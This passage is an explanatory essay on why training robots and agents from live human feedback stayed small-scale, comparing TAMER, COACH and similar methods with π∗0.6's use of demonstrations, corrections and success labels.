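Stored feedback becomes harder to use and probably less valuable as it goes out of date, but some attempts to reuse it have succeeded. Ji and Chen trained better agents from the recordings made for *GUIDE*, and TAMER+RL reused fixed models of a trainer's feedback.

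Some other kinds of human input stay useful for longer than live praise. If someone records that a robot folded a shirt correctly, the record stays true however much the robot improves. Amin and colleagues could therefore keep attempts by older versions of their robot's policy in the same dataset as new ones. Developers who expect to retrain a model many times have good reason to prefer this kind of data.

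### Can a trainer judge the action in time?

In the paper that introduced TAMER's main experiments, Knox and Stone write that the method might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't evaluate behaviour soon after it happens, because some of the behaviour is hidden or its results are delayed.

If this limit matters, live training should succeed mainly where a person can see at once whether an action was good. Most of the experiments fit this pattern. A person can tell before the task ends whether a Tetris piece leaves a hole or a robot is driving towards a ball.

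In one of the tasks for π∗0.6, by contrast, a robot has 200 seconds to make an espresso, which involves grinding the beans, pressing down the grounds, locking the filter holder into the machine, extracting the shot and serving it. A trainer would notice if the robot spilled the coffee, but she might not know whether it had pressed the grounds properly until the shot came out. If that happened a minute after the pressing, the mistake would be 3,000 movements in the past, because the robot makes 50 movements a second. TAMER's credit window, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, covers only about 30 movements.

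Researchers found ways around this limit, but each had a drawback. VI-TAMER needed a map, TAMER+RL needed a programmed reward function, and COACH's long trace also credited any unhelpful movements along the way. The need to judge quickly is therefore a good explanation for why the tasks stayed simple, but it doesn't explain why so few people trained agents on the simple tasks that worked.

### Did hand-made features hold it back?

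Much of the speed of early live training came from work researchers did beforehand. In the museum experiment, the program examined an 8-by-8 area around Mario and ranked what it found, with pits first, then monsters and other objects, then blocks. The agent received details of only the top two items, along with Mario's speed and whether he was next to a wall. The agent did not have to discover that pits matter, but someone would have to write a new ranking for a different game.

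A trainer without programming skills can't design the features an agent learns from, but this was probably not the main obstacle to live training. Deep TAMER in 2017 and Deep COACH in 2019 used neural networks to find useful features in images, yet most later studies with people were still small.

This is fairly strong evidence that hand-made features were not the main cause, but the test is imperfect because both methods still needed a researcher to prepare a network for each new environment. The model π∗0.6, by contrast, starts with broad visual knowledge because it builds on Gemma 3, a general network for images and text. A fairer test would let people give live rewards to a robot that starts with similar knowledge.

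### Was small enough for the purpose?

Chernova and Thomaz imagine a new house-cleaning robot that has to learn where its owners keep things and that one of their knives will rust in the dishwasher. No manufacturer can program the habits of every household in advance, so the owners have to be able to teach the robot.

For this purpose, a method needs to work for one person, with one robot, in a few minutes. Pooling feedback from a thousand strangers could even be a disadvantage, because their households have different habits. Knox and Stone see a benefit in letting a trainer choose the behaviour she prefers and change her mind later. Researchers with this goal had little reason to build a huge dataset, which helps explain why the sessions were short.

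But the same goal should also have led to many experiments in which ordinary people trained real robots, preferably at home, and the table contains none. Experts trained the physical robots, while ordinary people nearly always trained a character on a screen.

A lack of capable trainers doesn't seem to be the reason. In the noisy museum, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained Mario without any practice. Li and colleagues discarded data from 63 of them. About 53 of those, fewer than one in ten of all participants, had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the buttons at random after getting stuck, or interrupted their relatives. Physical robots are slower, harder to supervise and more likely to break things, so a screen was the practical choice for a large study.

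Research on teaching robots by demonstration had a similar gap. In 2014, Chernova and Thomaz wrote that the field had only recently begun to focus on data from people who were not robotics experts. Their chapter on future challenges starts with the topic "Real Users, Real Tasks."

### Who paid for it, and who needed it?

Public agencies supported much of the research. Knox and Stone acknowledge a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a learning program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Part of the work on COACH was done in a Washington State University laboratory supported by NASA, the NSF and the US Department of Agriculture.

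Money may have been a constraint. TAMER's main paper has two authors and COACH's has eight, while the paper on π∗0.6, a later robot project, has 55. An author count is only a rough guide to spending, and we can't tell from it whether more money would have made live training grow. A lack of results might equally have discouraged funders.

A few of the researchers had links to companies. MacGlashan worked at Cogitai when he and his colleagues published COACH. Robohub's profile *Brad Knox* describes TAMER's first developer as prototyping simple, lifelike robots at bots_alive in Austin. It mentions his many demonstrations of a trainable Tetris agent, but no product that used TAMER.

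The household robots on sale at the time needed little teaching. Chernova and Thomaz point out that a robot vacuum cleaner works in most homes because most homes have flat floors, so its owner only has to press a button. They contrast this with a robot that could clean the house, cook breakfast and do the laundry. Nobody could buy such a robot in 2014, so it had no owners to teach it.

If training on people's live reactions stayed small for lack of demand, it should grow once a popular product can use it. This has happened with software, at OpenAI and Cursor. Each company already had many users who were reacting to its model for their own reasons.

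The lack of a product fits the evidence best of the six explanations. It is consistent with the small number of trainers, the simple tasks and the near absence of ordinary people training physical robots. But software also differs from robots in other ways. A company can update every copy of a program within hours, and a programmer who rejects a suggestion spends no extra time on teaching. We can't use these examples to separate the effect of demand from that of feedback that takes almost no effort to give.

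### What do robots learn from now?

Several recent projects start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training π∗0.6, which is one of these models, involves three kinds of human input:

- In a **demonstration**, a person guides a robot through the task.
- For a **correction**, an expert watches the robot work and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake or is about to.
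- A **success label** records whether a whole attempt succeeded.

Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, says that with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The robot therefore also practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert ready to take over.

A program turns each success label into rewards for the whole attempt. Every step earns −1, except the last, which earns 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. Rewards are not discounted. No step earns more than 0, so positive reward cycles can't arise. Without the large penalty, failing after 1,000 steps would earn a higher total than succeeding after 5,000.

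A second network, the value function, predicts how many steps remain until success. Amin and colleagues use it to estimate the advantage of the robot's actions. Suppose the network predicts 3,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The rewards for those 50 steps total −50, so the advantage is:

−50 + (−2,900) − (−3,000) = 50

The robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction had been 3,100, perhaps because the robot had dropped something, the advantage would have been −150.

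During training, the model sees each action with a note on whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot does the task after training, the program sets this note to "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that went with good progress. COACH estimates the advantage from a trainer's signal, but this method calculates it from success labels and recorded attempts. It can recalculate the advantage whenever the policy changes, without anyone watching the old attempts again.

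On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled packaging boxes used in a factory. The improvement came from both practice and corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone.

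### Can a robot trust a correction?

Like live reward, a correction requires a person to watch the robot and respond at the right moment. But the person acts instead of judging, so the robot also learns what it should have done.

Amin and colleagues mark every correction as a good action, whatever advantage the value function would assign it. They call this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. But they observe that taking over is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections don't improve subtle aspects of behavior such as overall speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and help the robot discover how to succeed, and rely on practice for the rest.

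*ROVE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, is more sceptical and warns that a robot that copies its operator's corrections can also pick up hesitant, inefficient or mistaken movements. Instead, it learns a value function from experience of mixed quality, including videos of people, and uses this to decide what is worth learning. This method did better than the alternatives in its tests and kept improving over several rounds.

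Corrections can also be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. *BEE* (2026) presents a method that predicts how a person would correct each movement and how consistent the correction would be in each direction. It weights each direction by 1/σ², where σ² is the predicted variance. Suppose an operator's corrections to a gripper's height vary by about 1 mm and her sideways corrections by about 5 mm. The height then counts 25 times as much, and the robot has more freedom to find the best sideways position.

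Across three real tasks and one simulated one, this method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods that used the same amount of new robot data. It also needed the least human intervention on the real tasks. This supports using corrections selectively, but neither comparison tested corrections against live approval and disapproval.

Developers are also trying to automate the judging. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports that rewards from vision-language models, which interpret images and text, helped robots overcome several kinds of failure. If such rewards prove reliable, a robot could get frequent feedback during practice without a person watching. Someone would still have to check that the model's judgements match what people want.

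### What does a minute of human time provide?

The different kinds of input produce very different amounts of data. The robot arms used with π∗0.6 receive 50 commands a second, so a one-minute demonstration contains 3,000 actions. Each action specifies a position for all twelve joints and both grippers. The other rates below follow from the figures for Deep TAMER, GUIDE and the 2017 experiments with clips:

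| Human input | Data from one minute |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3,000 actions |
| Correction | 3,000 actions for each minute that the person is in control |
| Live button presses | About 67 signals |
| Continuous live ratings | 120 ratings |
| Comparisons between clips | 12 to 20 choices |
| Success labels | 0.3 labels, if someone watches a 200-second attempt in full |

These numbers don't directly measure how much an agent learns. Two actions a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so 3,000 of them contain much less information than 3,000 separate examples. By contrast, a single success label applies to all 10,000 actions in a 200-second attempt, although the value function must estimate which ones mattered. An expert who supervises a robot for an hour may control it for only a few minutes.

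The training results don't give a clear ranking either. The TurtleBot learned each behaviour from less than two minutes of live reward, while π∗0.6 drew on at least 600,000 minutes of demonstrations. But the TurtleBot chose between five actions, using measurements that researchers designed for two particular objects. π∗0.6 can fold 11 types of clothing, make coffee and assemble boxes, and it shares its demonstrations across many tasks and robots.

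Each kind of input also requires different skills. A person has to be able to control the robot to demonstrate or correct a movement, and for π∗0.6 this was a job for experts. She only has to recognise a properly folded shirt to label an attempt as a success. Success labels therefore keep the main advantage that Knox and Stone claimed for evaluative feedback. They are also much easier to give than live reward, because the rater doesn't have to react within a second or work out which movement was responsible.
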